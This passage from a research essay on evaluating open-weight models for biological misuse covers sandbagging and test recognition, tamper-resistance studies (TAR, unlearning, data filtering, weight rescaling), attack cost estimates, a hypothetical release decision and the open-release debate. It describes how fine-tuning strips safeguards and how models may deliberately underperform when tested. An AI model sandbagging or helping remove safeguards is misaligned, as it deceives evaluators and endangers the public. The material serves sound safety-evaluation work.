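Evaluators then use the best result as the score, since an adversary would use the best version. But the highest of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck. To reduce this effect, evaluators can choose the best version on one set of questions and score it once on another. Wallace and colleagues did something similar in the hacking half of their study. They used one set of challenges to decide when to stop training and kept the hardest set for the final score.

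The report on an evaluation should also state whether the model could search the web, run programs, use biological design software or consult other models, and how the score changed without each of these. This shows which abilities an adversary could easily gain by giving the model tools. Later readers can also see which tools have since improved and judge whether the evaluation needs repeating.

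A detailed public account of successful tampering would be a guide for adversaries. Wallace and colleagues described their training only in general terms and did not release the altered weights. This was sensible, but it means that outsiders must largely trust that the tampering was done well. Developers could give the complete record to a government testing body such as CAISI or AISI and publish only the scores, budgets and number of attempts.

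### Models that recognize tests

Even a well-funded evaluation could fail if the model underperformed on purpose, which researchers often call sandbagging. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. It differs from sandbagging because a model could recognize every test and still do its best on each one.

The evidence for open models mostly concerns whether they recognize that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examines 15 models with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters, including the smaller gpt-oss model. The researchers recorded each model's internal activity as it processed prompts that implied either a test or normal use. They used these records to build simple classifiers, called probes, and checked whether the probes could tell the two kinds of prompt apart in a different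 dataset. The probes were generally more accurate in larger models. The researchers describe this relationship as a power law and hope it can be used to predict the behavior of future models.

That hope is premature, mainly because the study did not measure whether any model concealed an ability. It shows that information about being tested may be present inside open models, which is necessary for sandbagging but far from sufficient. The researchers also left the Qwen models out of the main analysis because they did not follow the trend, and suggested that those models might have seen test material in training. For each model, they built a probe for every layer and reported the best one, which gives larger models more chances of a high score because they tend to have more layers. Some test prompts ask outright whether the model knows it is being evaluated, while ordinary ones include a request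 for a lecture, so a probe may partly detect a style of question.

Malicious fine-tuning should expose some sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), because it trains the model to give correct answers. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model sometimes does. If a sandbagging model gives the right answer once in 100 attempts, the training can reward that attempt and make right answers more common, but if it never gives the right answer, there is nothing to reward. Training on worked solutions can teach the model to imitate correct answers it would never have produced, but someone has to write the solutions. Evaluators who suspect sandbagging should therefore use both methods.

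When a score rises after fine-tuning, evaluators also have to work out whether the training added knowledge or brought out knowledge the model already had. Suppose they train it briefly on plant biology and its score on virology, which the training did not cover, rises from 30 to 55 percent. Training on plant biology cannot have taught it that much virology. The model must already have had the knowledge but been refusing or misunderstanding the questions, and evaluators should be able to tell which from its earlier answers.

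Evaluators can also test their own procedure. They could take a model with a known score, train a copy to do badly unless the prompt contains a password, and give the copy to a team that does not know the password. If the original scores 60, the copy scores 20, and the team's tampering raises the copy's score to 58, the team has recovered 38 of the 40 hidden points. A team that recovered only 10 could not justifiably conclude that another model is incapable. Recovering most of the points would be less conclusive evidence about the procedure, because underperformance that engineers train in quickly may be easier to remove than underperformance that developed over a long training process.

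Open weights let evaluators inspect and alter the model's internal activity during a test. Earlier research cited in the 2025 study found that altering this activity can strengthen or suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. An evaluator could suppress that recognition and run the biology questions again. A large rise in the score would suggest that the first result was too low. If the score stayed the same, sandbagging would be less likely, provided that the intervention had worked and had not damaged the model's knowledge of biology.

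## Testing whether built-in safeguards survive modification

The cost claim is that restoring a dangerous ability would take more resources than the adversary has. To test it, evaluators tamper with a protected model until the dangerous ability returns. The effort this takes is the model's tamper resistance. This measurement is easy to get wrong. Researchers reported that one safeguard resisted thousands of steps of further training, but another team then broke it by running the same attacks a few more times.

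### Hiding knowledge and leaving it out

Refusal training, the most common safeguard, leaves a model's hazardous knowledge in place, so an adversary only has to undo a habit.

Unlearning tries to remove hazardous knowledge after the model has acquired it. Engineers typically adjust the weights so that hazardous text scrambles the model's internal activity, while also training on ordinary text to preserve its other abilities. Circuit breaking is a well-known example. But the scrambled knowledge may still be recoverable.

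Data filtering keeps hazardous documents out of the training data, so an adversary has to teach the model the missing material. This should take longer than recovering knowledge the model already has. The model may still infer part of the missing material from related documents that the filter let through.

Fine-tuning a protected model on harmless text helps show whether its dangerous knowledge is hidden or missing, since harmless text cannot teach the model anything dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind using Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but models trained on filtered data showed no improvement on hazardous biology.

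To put a number on resistance, evaluators choose a test of the dangerous ability and a target score, usually that of an identical model without the safeguard. If t(A) is the effort that attack A needs to reach the target, then

tamper resistance = the smallest t(A) among all the attacks the adversary could try.

The smallest value matters because an adversary can choose the attack that takes the least effort. If no attack reaches the target, the evaluators know only that resistance exceeds the largest effort they tested. They also have to check that the model is still useful, because a model overwritten with random numbers would withstand almost any attack.

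### The dispute over TAR

The best-known claim of strong resistance concerns a form of unlearning called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) first scrambled a model's hazardous knowledge. They then repeatedly simulated a short fine-tuning attack and adjusted the model's pre-attack weights to make the same attack less effective.

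The researchers applied TAR to an eight-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta and attacked the resulting model in 28 ways. Most attacks lasted 1,000 steps and some lasted 5,000, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of text. The table shows accuracy on the biology questions in WMDP, the multiple-choice test of weapons-relevant facts, where random guessing would score 25 percent.

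| Safeguard | Before the attacks | Average after 28 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU, an earlier unlearning method | 31.2% | 57.7% |
| TAR | 24.0% | 31.3% |

An average is the wrong summary for a claim about the worst case. If 26 attacks had left the model at 28.5 percent and the other two had brought it to 68 percent, the average would still be 31.3 percent, even though the safeguard had failed. In the actual tests, TAR similarly did not withstand two of the 28 attacks, both of which used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a popular, low-compute technique that trains a small set of added weights. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged this and expected later work to fix it easily.

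Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found a more basic problem with the original tests, which ran the attacks too few times to show how well they could work. Using the published TAR model and the original team's code, they ran three of the original attacks five times each with different random seeds, which change incidental details such as the order of the training examples. For all three attacks, the best run brought accuracy above 60 percent, close to that of the unprotected model. The original paper's figures fell within the range of the new results, so they were genuine, but an adversary whose first attempt fails can run the attack again.

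Other small changes helped the attacker. Attacks succeeded more reliably with widely used training software than with the original team's program, and a slightly different training schedule made them succeed consistently. TAR seems to have worked partly by making the first few steps of an attack disruptive enough to break the model, and a gentler start avoids this. Training on biology text the model was supposed to remember also restored most of its accuracy on the hazardous questions, which suggests TAR had hidden the knowledge.

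An evaluator could bypass the safeguard in the first published version of the model without modifying it. The model scored near chance on the bare questions, but above 45 percent when Qi and colleagues put them in its normal chat format and read its full answers. Tamirisa's team then released a second version, after finding biology material in the data meant to preserve the model's other abilities. This version no longer had the weakness, but it often answered questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense.

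The damage extended well beyond biology. The second version's score on arithmetic word problems fell from 74.4 to 4.8 percent, and its score on a programming test fell from 54.7 to 21.1 percent. The original paper measured general ability with a multiple-choice knowledge test, on which accuracy fell less, from 67.3 to 54.9 percent. The protected model also answered more harmful requests on other subjects. On one set, its rate of harmful answers rose from 4.3 to 18.8 percent.

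These results refute the original claim of resistance to thousands of steps. TAR may still make attacks harder in some cases, as Qi and colleagues acknowledge, but a developer could not base a safety claim on it. They recommend that developers state exactly which attacks a safeguard is meant to withstand, as burglary ratings do for safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can resist an expert with a specified set of common tools for 15 minutes. It does not cover other tools or longer attempts.

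### Refusal training under nine attacks

A claim like the one for TAR is hard to check when each team chooses its own attacks and scoring. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) standardized both in *TAMPERBENCH*. They attacked 21 open-weight models of up to about eight billion parameters in nine ways, trying up to 40 variants of each attack on each model. Five of the models were versions of Llama to which other researchers had added defenses such as TAR.

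The main score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge. Without this condition, the version of one Qwen model rated most harmful was one that had dropped from 59 to 18 percent on that test, so it would try to help with any request but would be of little use.

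Within this limit, at least one attack raised each model's harmfulness score above 0.74. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but it also cut general knowledge accuracy from about 45 to 18 percent before any attack, partly because some answers were in the wrong format. In a separate experiment, Hossain and colleagues applied each of seven defenses to three models, and none withstood all the attacks without damaging the model. Attacks succeeded as completely on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters as on the small ones, which suggests that size offers no protection.

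The defenses did better against a weaker attack that used few training steps and only 2 percent harmful data. One of them, Booster, reduced a Qwen model's harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defense could help a company avoid accidentally eroding a model's safety training when fine-tuning it on the company's own documents, but it would not stop someone who wants to remove the safeguards.

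One of the nine attacks requires no training. It leaves the weights unchanged and alters the model's internal activity as it runs. It had a comparatively mild effect on the models with seven or eight billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues tried a related method on their filtered models and found it surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions, but not when they hid the answer options. They suspect that it made the models better at guessing. Tse and colleagues want evaluators to test the full range of changes that a downloader could make, including deleting some of the weights and merging two models. They report that existing safeguards typically fail against at least one of these changes.

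TamperBench tests how readily a model answers harmful requests in general, so it provides no direct evidence about biological ability. Hossain and colleagues also did not use it on models trained on filtered data. But they point to a pattern that Casper and colleagues found in reviewing research on all kinds of safeguards. Papers that propose a defense often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, whereas teams that attack other people's defenses put the best resistance at several hundred. TAR fits this pattern. People who build a safeguard usually test it against the attacks they designed it to resist, and they have less reason to keep attacking it once it holds.

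### Filtering the training data of a language model

Data filtering has produced the strongest results so far. To test it, O'Brien and colleagues, from the nonprofit EleutherAI and AISI, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. The models differed only in their training data, and each was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of words associated with hazardous biology. This discarded about 8 percent of the documents, many of them surely harmless. A less strict version ran the flagged documents from the last phase of training through a small classifier and restored those classified as safe. The classifier used less than 1 percent of the computing power used to train the model, so filtering adds little computation for a developer already training a model.

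A model can get 46 percent of WMDP's biology questions right by always picking the longest answer, compared with the 25 percent expected from random guessing. The team therefore dropped the questions that other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version in which the model does not see the options side by side.

On the harder version, the filtered models scored at about chance. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in reading comprehension, common sense or general knowledge outside biology. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on scientific text related to biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models still resisted this training, and the team reported a more than tenfold improvement over circuit breaking and similar methods.

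A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about published biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract that contained each answer. A user who has the right document, or a search tool that finds it, can therefore supply some of the knowledge the model lacks. They argue that the model adds little in this situation, because the same user could search without it. This argument is more convincing for a fact stated in an abstract than for a problem that requires combining several papers or applying them to a failed experiment.

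Circuit breaking made up for this weakness, since models that had it could not use the hazardous text even when given it. However, none of the defenses, alone or combined, withstood an attack that first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the text. The team also trained models on deliberately false biology, to make them misinformed as well as ignorant. This did not clearly help, and it often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps because any text that sounded like biology taught them to guess better.

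The study provides only limited evidence about leading models because its models were small and had no training as assistants. Even the unfiltered model was not an expert, because the team stopped training it once it scored above 50 percent on the full set of WMDP biology questions. Always picking the longest answer scores only a little lower. Filtering may be less effective in a model that can infer the missing facts, or more effective in one that would otherwise have learned a lot from the removed documents.

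The only evidence from a model near the frontier is discouraging. OpenAI reduced the amount of biology-related data in gpt-oss's training. It did not do this for o4-mini, a closed model with similar scores on general tests, so Wallace and colleagues expected o4-mini to do better in biology. Instead, gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would predict, and they concluded that filtering had brought no "easy wins".

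They add that this might be mildly good news, because if removing the data made little difference, an adversary may gain little by putting it back. Further training would then be less of a threat, but only because the model had kept most of its ability anyway. The result does not refute *Deep Ignorance*, because OpenAI only reduced some material, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed anything suspicious, and gpt-oss and o4-mini differ in more than their biology data. A fair test would require training two frontier models that differ only in the filter, which would be extremely expensive.

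### Whether ignorance slows an attacker

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model's lack of information about a subject does not guarantee that it will learn the subject slowly. Its extreme case is an artificial model that contains no information about the right answers and still learns them in a single step. The result challenges the argument that filtering resists tampering because a model needs many steps to learn what it never knew.

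The argument depends on the fact that very different weights can produce the same answers. For example, a tiny model that multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, gives the same answers with a = 1 and b = 1 as with a = 10 and b = 0.1, because the product is 1 in both cases. In the simplest kind of training, however, one small step changes the product by an amount proportional to a² + b². That sum is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second, so the second model initially learns about 50 times as fast, a difference that testers could not detect by asking the two models questions.

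Rosati and colleagues applied the same idea to two of the *Deep Ignorance* models. They rescaled some weights without changing the models' answers, then trained each model on biology questions from WMDP for 293 steps. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs.

| Model | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
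| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling took a single pass over part of the weights and needed no extra data. After it, the filtered model caught up on the questions it had trained on. When the unfiltered model was rescaled the other way, it looked more resistant than the filtered one, although it had seen all the hazardous documents. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the apparent resistance was an artifact of how the weights were arranged.

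This conclusion is stronger than their experiment supports. On new questions, which are the better test of knowledge, the rescaled filtered model still scored 6 points below the unfiltered one. With only three runs that vary by several points, the gap could be a remaining effect of the filter or chance. The attack was also short and used the most basic training method, and later in the paper the authors limit their conclusion to these runs and this budget. The 10,000-step result in *Deep Ignorance* came from a different attack, on scientific text, and may hold up better. The experiment shows that the number of steps depends partly on incidental properties of the weights that an adversary can change with very little effort. Evaluators who report a step count should therefore try such changes first.

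### Filtered models of proteins and genomes

Some biological models learn from sequences of amino acids or DNA instead of ordinary text. They can suggest new sequences or predict how a mutation will affect a protein, and their developers usually publish the weights. The main safeguard is filtering, in which developers leave the sequences of some or all viruses out of the training data so that the model will be poor at working with them.

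In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured how well filtering works and how hard it is to undo. The team, which included AISI researchers, trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on data with and without viral proteins.

Filtering worked at first. One test measures the correlation between a model's ranking of mutations and laboratory measurements, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Filtering lowered the largest model's correlation on viral proteins by 0.124 and hardly affected other proteins. The loss was greater in larger models, mainly because the unfiltered models improved faster with size. Most of the loss came from a single family of viruses, and some others showed almost none, so an average over all viruses would be misleading about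 how well a filter protects against any one of them.

The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences until they matched the unfiltered ones. In the most expensive case, this took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end processor and cost $47 to $79. Larger models cost more to restore, which is encouraging for the method. But even if a much larger model cost a hundred times as much, the price would be about $8,000, a small fraction of the million-dollar budget OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss.

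In an earlier study, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) examined how closely an adversary's data has to match what the filter removed. They introduced a set of tests called BioRiskEval and used it on Evo 2, a genome model with 7 billion parameters. Evo 2's developers had excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, organisms such as animals and plants, from its training data.

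The researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on several related viral species and tested it on one they had held back. Within 50 steps, which took 0.72 processor-hours and would cost less than $2 at $2.50 an hour, the model predicted the held-back species' sequences about as well as the harmless ones from its original training. The effect was much weaker when they held back a whole genus, which is a group of related species. In one case, 1,000 steps improved the model's predictions somewhat, and in another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference. A filter that removes one dangerous species but keeps its close relatives therefore offers little protection, while one that removes a broader group takes more work to undo.

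Wei and colleagues also predicted the effects of viral mutations from the filtered model's internal activity, using a simple statistical method and no fine-tuning. The predictions were about as good as those from a comparable model trained without a filter. The filtered model had apparently learned general rules from other organisms that also apply to viruses, which supports Rosati's point that harmless data can contain knowledge relevant to a dangerous task.

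These studies show that a filter works only until someone trains the model on the missing data, and much of the missing viral sequence data is available in public databases. They are weaker evidence about the danger, because predicting a sequence well is different from designing a virus that works, and some of the recovered abilities were modest to begin with. After 29 processor-hours of training, the correlation between Evo 2's predictions and measured mutation effects rose from 0.034 to 0.164, which is close to the level of an unfiltered model but still weak.

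### Steps, dollars, data and skill

Most claims of tamper resistance still give a number of training steps instead of a cost. Suppose a safeguard withstands 10,000 steps, and eight rented processors complete them in five hours at $2.50 per processor-hour. The attack costs

8 × 5 × $2.50 = $100.

The real figure for *Deep Ignorance* is similar. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of its full fine-tuning attacks took about 10 processor-hours, or $50 at $5 an hour, and they treat this as the approximate price of reversing the filter. O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as resistant up to that point, so it may be safer to read $50 as the cost of the largest attack they tried. Either way, the 10,000 steps cost about half a cent each, so improving a model's resistance from 500 steps to 10,000 only raises the price of an attack from $2.50 to $50. A lone attacker with less than $1,000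 could afford either.

Steps are not a consistent unit, because the amount of text processed in each step varies. A step in the protein study covered more than eight times as many tokens as a step in *Deep Ignorance*, although each of the protein study's tokens was only one amino acid. Token counts are better, but they don't account for model size, and processing a token takes far more compute in a large model than in a small one.

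*DETER* (2026), a study of safeguards built in during pretraining, instead reports the ratio of the tokens needed to attack a protected model to the tokens needed to attack a model trained on filtered data. This ratio makes it easy to compare methods within one experiment, but it can make a weak safeguard look strong. If an attack on the filtered model costs $2, a safeguard five times as resistant raises the cost to $10. In the medical-text experiments in *DETER*, every protected model matched an unfiltered one within 100 steps. The largest of these models had only about a billion parameters and the text was ordinary medical writing, so the result may not apply to a leading language model. Still, neither this result nor Rosati's experiments give a reason to raise the estimate of several hundred steps that Casper and colleagues took from independent tests.

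Data may be a greater obstacle than computing. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models with 24,453 ready-made documents from the creators of WMDP, who spent more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests. O'Brien's team estimates that a good fine-tuning set could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help, and that truly hazardous material might be even harder to assemble than this fairly harmless substitute. By that estimate, the data would cost hundreds of times as much as the computing.

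This protection is stronger for some subjects than for others. Public databases already collect viral sequences, whereas practical laboratory knowledge is scattered, and much of it was never written down. Documents that a developer filters out of a web collection also remain on the web. A stronger open model might write some of the training material, and once somebody compiles a good dataset, others can copy it. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents their filter had removed, presumably for this reason.

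Evaluators could measure what data an attacker needs by fine-tuning copies of the same model on sets of text increasingly close to the hazardous subject: general prose, ordinary biology, a neighboring specialty, and a proxy for the hazardous material itself. If ordinary biology restores the hazardous ability, as it did with TAR, getting the data would not hinder an attacker. If only the last set works, evaluators can estimate how much that set would cost to assemble and how many people could assemble it. The experiments with related viral species are an early version of this test.

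O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can fine-tune a model for 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment, code and expertise to continue for thousands more. Making a safeguard take more steps to remove therefore stops hardly anyone who can start. To find out who a safeguard does stop, evaluators could give the protected model to teams of different abilities, from students with standard software to experienced engineers, and record how many succeed and how long they take. None of these studies made this comparison, and their attackers were all researchers who knew the safeguards well.

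With invented but plausible figures, the full price of an attack might look like this.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 20 attempts at $100 | $2,000 |
| Engineering | 200 hours at $100 | $20,000 |
| Data | One specialist dataset | $50,000 |
| Total | | $72,000 |

Computing accounts for less than 3 percent of the total cost. A safeguard that withstood ten times as many steps would add $18,000, or 25 percent. One that forced the adversary to assemble twice as much specialist data would add $50,000, or almost 70 percent. A developer who wants to make tampering expensive should therefore focus first on increasing the amount of data it requires.

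The attack would cost $72,000, which is more than nearly all of the European terrorist plots described earlier, but a company or well-funded group could easily afford it. If the attacker published its dataset, the next one would pay at most $22,000. Developers who make cost claims should therefore report at least two prices, one for an adversary who starts from nothing and one for an adversary who already has the data.

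## Combining the evidence into a release decision

A developer has to use benchmark scores, tampering results and any human trials to decide whether to publish a model's weights. A hypothetical model called Heron illustrates this decision. Its figures are invented, but they amount to better evidence than most publishers of open weights have reported so far.

### The decision for Heron

Heron is a large language model whose developer filtered hazardous biology out of the training data. The developer makes the inability claim that, for two years after release, no version of Heron that someone could make for $1 million will enable a person with an undergraduate science degree to produce a known agent capable of killing thousands, unless that person could have done so with the tools of 2021.

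The main test has 400 private short-answer questions about experiments that went wrong. Before running it, the developer asks a panel of outside biologists at what score they would stop expecting a novice who relied on the model to get stuck. Their answers range from 45 to 60 percent and average 50. The developer takes 50 percent as the danger level, subtracts 8 points as a safety margin, and publishes a rule that it will release the weights only if the whole 95 percent confidence interval for the strongest tampered version's score lies below 42 percent.

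Testers then tamper with Heron at two budgets. The smaller, $20,000, pays for standard software and an existing collection of documents. The larger, $1 million, pays for specialists to assemble new training data and for several teams to work independently.

| Version of Heron | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 5% | 2.9–7.1% |
| Refusals removed | 24% | 19.8–28.2% |
| Best version for $20,000 | 29% | 24.6–33.4% |
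| Best version for $1 million | 37% | 32.3–41.7% |

The last interval is 37 ± 1.96 × √(0.37 × 0.63 / 400), or 37 ± 4.7 points. Its upper end is 41.7, so Heron passes by 0.3 points. The developer ran no human trial, and it could defend only some claims with the evidence it has.

| Claim | Supported? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The testers could not bring Heron to the danger level for $1 million | Yes | The whole interval lies below 50% |
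| Heron will not enable the specified novice for two years | Only if the panel and the margin are right | No trial connects these scores with what novices achieve |
| Bringing Heron to the danger level would cost at least $10 million | No | The score rose 8 points between the two budgets and may still be rising |
| Heron adds little to existing open models | Only at $20,000 | The testers spent no more than that on the best rival, which scored 31% |
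| Heron would not help a trained virologist | No | The panel considered only novices |

The missing trial would matter more if Heron had scored high. In the 2025 studies, novices gained far more from AI on written questions than in the laboratory, so a written score is more likely to overstate a model's practical help than to understate it. But that pattern comes from very few studies, and none of them used a model that an expert had altered.

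The panel's answers affect the release decision more than the error bar does. If the developer had used the most cautious biologist's figure of 45 percent, the release line would have been 37 percent and Heron would have failed. Reporting only the average hides this effect, so developers should publish the full range of answers.

### If the interval crosses the line

Suppose the million-dollar version had scored 40 percent, with an interval from 35.2 to 44.8 percent. The score would still be below the line, and a developer eager to publish might report only that, but the rule would forbid release. The result would leave open whether Heron is dangerous. Given the same uncertainty, the developer of a closed model could still release it behind classifiers and monitoring, but Heron's developer would not have those safeguards.

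More questions would narrow the interval. If the score stayed at 40 percent, the developer would need about 2,300 questions to bring the upper end below 42 percent. On a test as small as TroubleshootingBench, the interval around even the original score of 37 percent would reach 50 percent.

The developer could also improve the filter, train the model again and repeat the test with new questions. It should then report every attempt. A model whose true score is exactly at the pass threshold has about a 2.5 percent chance of passing one test by luck, but about a 12 percent chance of passing at least one of five.

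A rule should prevent the developer from getting a failed model to pass by loosening the test. If the developer shortened its claim from two years to one and halved the margin, the pass threshold would rise to 46 percent and the failed model would pass, even though the weights would be just as available in the second year.

These intervals measure only the uncertainty from the choice of test questions, so they don't account for the possibility that the testers missed the best attack.

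### Sizing the safety margin

A mistake about an open model lasts longer than the same mistake about a closed one. If a company discovers after three months that its closed model is too helpful, and needs another month to restrict it, the public is exposed for four months. With an open model, the exposure lasts through the two years that the claim covers and for as long afterward as anyone finds the model useful. Heron's margin also has to cover any better tools that appear during that time.

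Developers can estimate how much to allow for gains after release by retesting their older models with current tools and tampering methods. Heron's developer retested two earlier models and found that each had gained about 4 points a year since release, which suggests allowing about 8 points for two years. Two models provide limited evidence for a forecast, but the estimate is based on measurements.

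The 8-point margin could still be much too small. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, announced in August 2026, has the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public since June. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement to further training. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4. These are Z.ai's own figures, they concern hacking, and few adversaries have Z.ai's skill or computing power. But everyone who had downloaded GLM-5.2 already had the starting point. The margin is meant for gradual improvement and would not protect against a 30-point jump in biology, which would take Heron from 37 to 67 percent.

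### Releasing in stages

A developer can delay the irreversible step of releasing the weights by staging the release. People first use the model on the developer's own servers, where the developer can watch for misuse and withdraw access. Outside testers then get deeper access, and the developer releases the weights only if the testers find nothing that breaks the release rule. For Heron, teams that had no part in building it would repeat the million-dollar tampering test.

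The developer could let these teams fine-tune the model without giving them the weights. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer preparing an open release has reason not to restrict what data people use at this stage, because it wants to see realistic misuse before it releases the weights. For biology, only vetted testers should have that freedom.

The more technical compromises between releasing and withholding a model's weights are less promising. A developer can keep part of the model on its servers and distribute the rest, but attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part, and nobody knows what that would cost for a large model. The developer can also distribute an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Casper and colleagues report that this is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, and GLM-5.3 has 753 billion.

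Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in simple stages. It announced the model on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights for about two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. Cyber risk, not biological risk, prompted the delay. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* describes a tiered program in which selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights. (Concordia had written a risk framework with Z.ai, so he is not an independent source.) IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* (2026) reports that Z.ai published the weights after the two weeks.

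The delay gave some defenders a head start. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts it with the policy of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to stay registered while they use the companies' most capable hacking models. But Z.ai announced the approximate release date before the review was finished, and its model card gives no results from the review. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any finding would have stopped the release. A stage works as a checkpoint only if the developer commits in advance to stopping the release if a specific result occurs.

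The card also lists no test of biological misuse, and a two-week delay would do less to reduce that risk. Software companies can fix some flaws and distribute the fixes in two weeks, but nobody can develop a vaccine in that time, let alone distribute one. Two weeks is also too short for a laboratory trial, since participants in the 2025 trial spent eight weeks on their tasks. For biology, a staged release mainly gives the developer time to find out whether to publish at all, and the developer should plan for a delay of months.

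### Testing again after release

Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modify or use GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. The model's page on Hugging Face has shown about 410,000 downloads in a month, 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. New tests cannot bring any of these back, but they can show whether the original safety claim is still true. Heron's developer should test again when:

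- someone publishes a tampering method that sharply raises the scores of a similar model;
- new biological software or agent tools become easy to connect to the model;
- a dataset appears that contains much of what the filter removed;
- a stronger open model becomes available that could write training material for Heron;
- a human trial shows that novices get more help than expected from a model with a similar score;
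- investigators find that someone used Heron, or a model derived from it, in an attempted attack.

It should also test every six months or so, because tools can improve in steps too small to prompt a test. The human trial is a special case because it changes the danger level, not the score. If a trial showed that models scoring 35 percent already helped novices substantially, Heron would fail without anyone testing it again.

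If a bad result appears after release, the developer can't recall the model, but it can ask hosting sites to remove it, warn governments and DNA suppliers, and hold back the successor. Casper and colleagues describe methods for working out a model's ancestry from its weights, which could help hosting sites find altered copies under other names. Licenses offer some control over large businesses. For example, IlSoftware.it reports that GLM-5.3's license requires a security review by Z.ai for certain hosting companies above a revenue threshold. These measures don't stop an attacker from using a private copy. However, a developer who learns that Heron's margin was too small can set a larger one for the next release.

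### The dispute over open release

A test result can show whether a safety claim holds, but people who agree on the result may still disagree about whether to release the model. The main public statement in favor of openness is Microsoft's open letter of July 24, 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. It had 25 signatories on the first day (Lichtenberg, 2026) and 235 by August 2 (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

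The signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions use advanced AI without training their own models or depending on one supplier. They concede that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but reply that closed models can also fail or be breached in ways outsiders cannot see, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. In one case the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the company's investigators used GLM-5.2 because the safeguards on leading closed models blocked them.

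That argument is good for hacking but weaker for biology, which the letter does not mention. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this objection three days later in a company post. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly weaponize a pandemic virus with widely available materials, while defending against the virus would take years even in the best case. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a blog summary of earlier RAND work, also reports that biology currently favors attackers, though defenders have more money and better facilities.

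Amodei opposes banning open weights as a category, and calls models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also rejects the idea of forbidding American companies to use Chinese open models, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American companies. He wants mandatory tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and concedes that these would have to be global to work. (Anthropic sells closed models, and many signatories of the letter sell chips, cloud services or products built on open ones. Google and OpenAI signed even though they also sell closed models.)

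The two sides are closer than they appear in public. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", and Amodei wants testing to settle whether open models are more dangerous. The signatories' standard is hard to apply in biology, where a demonstrated harm could be an epidemic. Testing before release can't fully answer Amodei's question either, because it measures only the attacker's side of his comparison. Heron's score doesn't measure how fast vaccine makers could respond with Heron's help. That speed also depends on factories, regulators and hospitals.

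Another argument for release is that it could prevent more deaths than it causes. Some of the people most worried about humanity losing control of very powerful AI systems think open weights reduce this danger, because independent researchers can retrain the models and study their internals, and the public can see more clearly what AI can do. Suppose publishing a model that helps amateurs raised the yearly probability of a pandemic that kills 30 million people by 0.3 percentage points. That would cause 0.003 × 30 million = 90,000 expected deaths a year. If losing control of AI would kill 4 billion people, a release that lowered the probability of that by 0.01 percentage points would save 0.0001 × 4 billion = 400,000 lives in expectation, more than four years' worth of the expected pandemic deaths.

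It would be hard to justify 90,000 deaths a year by economic benefits alone. At $3 million a life, those deaths amount to $270 billion a year. The release would have to add that much to what the same model would contribute if it stayed on its developer's servers.

The argument depends on the 0.01 percentage points, which nobody has measured. Open weights might instead increase the danger by speeding up AI development, and their benefit would shrink if companies gave independent researchers closer access to closed models. The balance also changes as models improve, because a model that could help design new weapons would raise the expected deaths well above 90,000. Still, the argument shows why someone might favor releasing a model that fails a safety test. A developer that does so on these grounds should say that the model is dangerous and explain why it is releasing the model anyway.

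### Defenses outside the model

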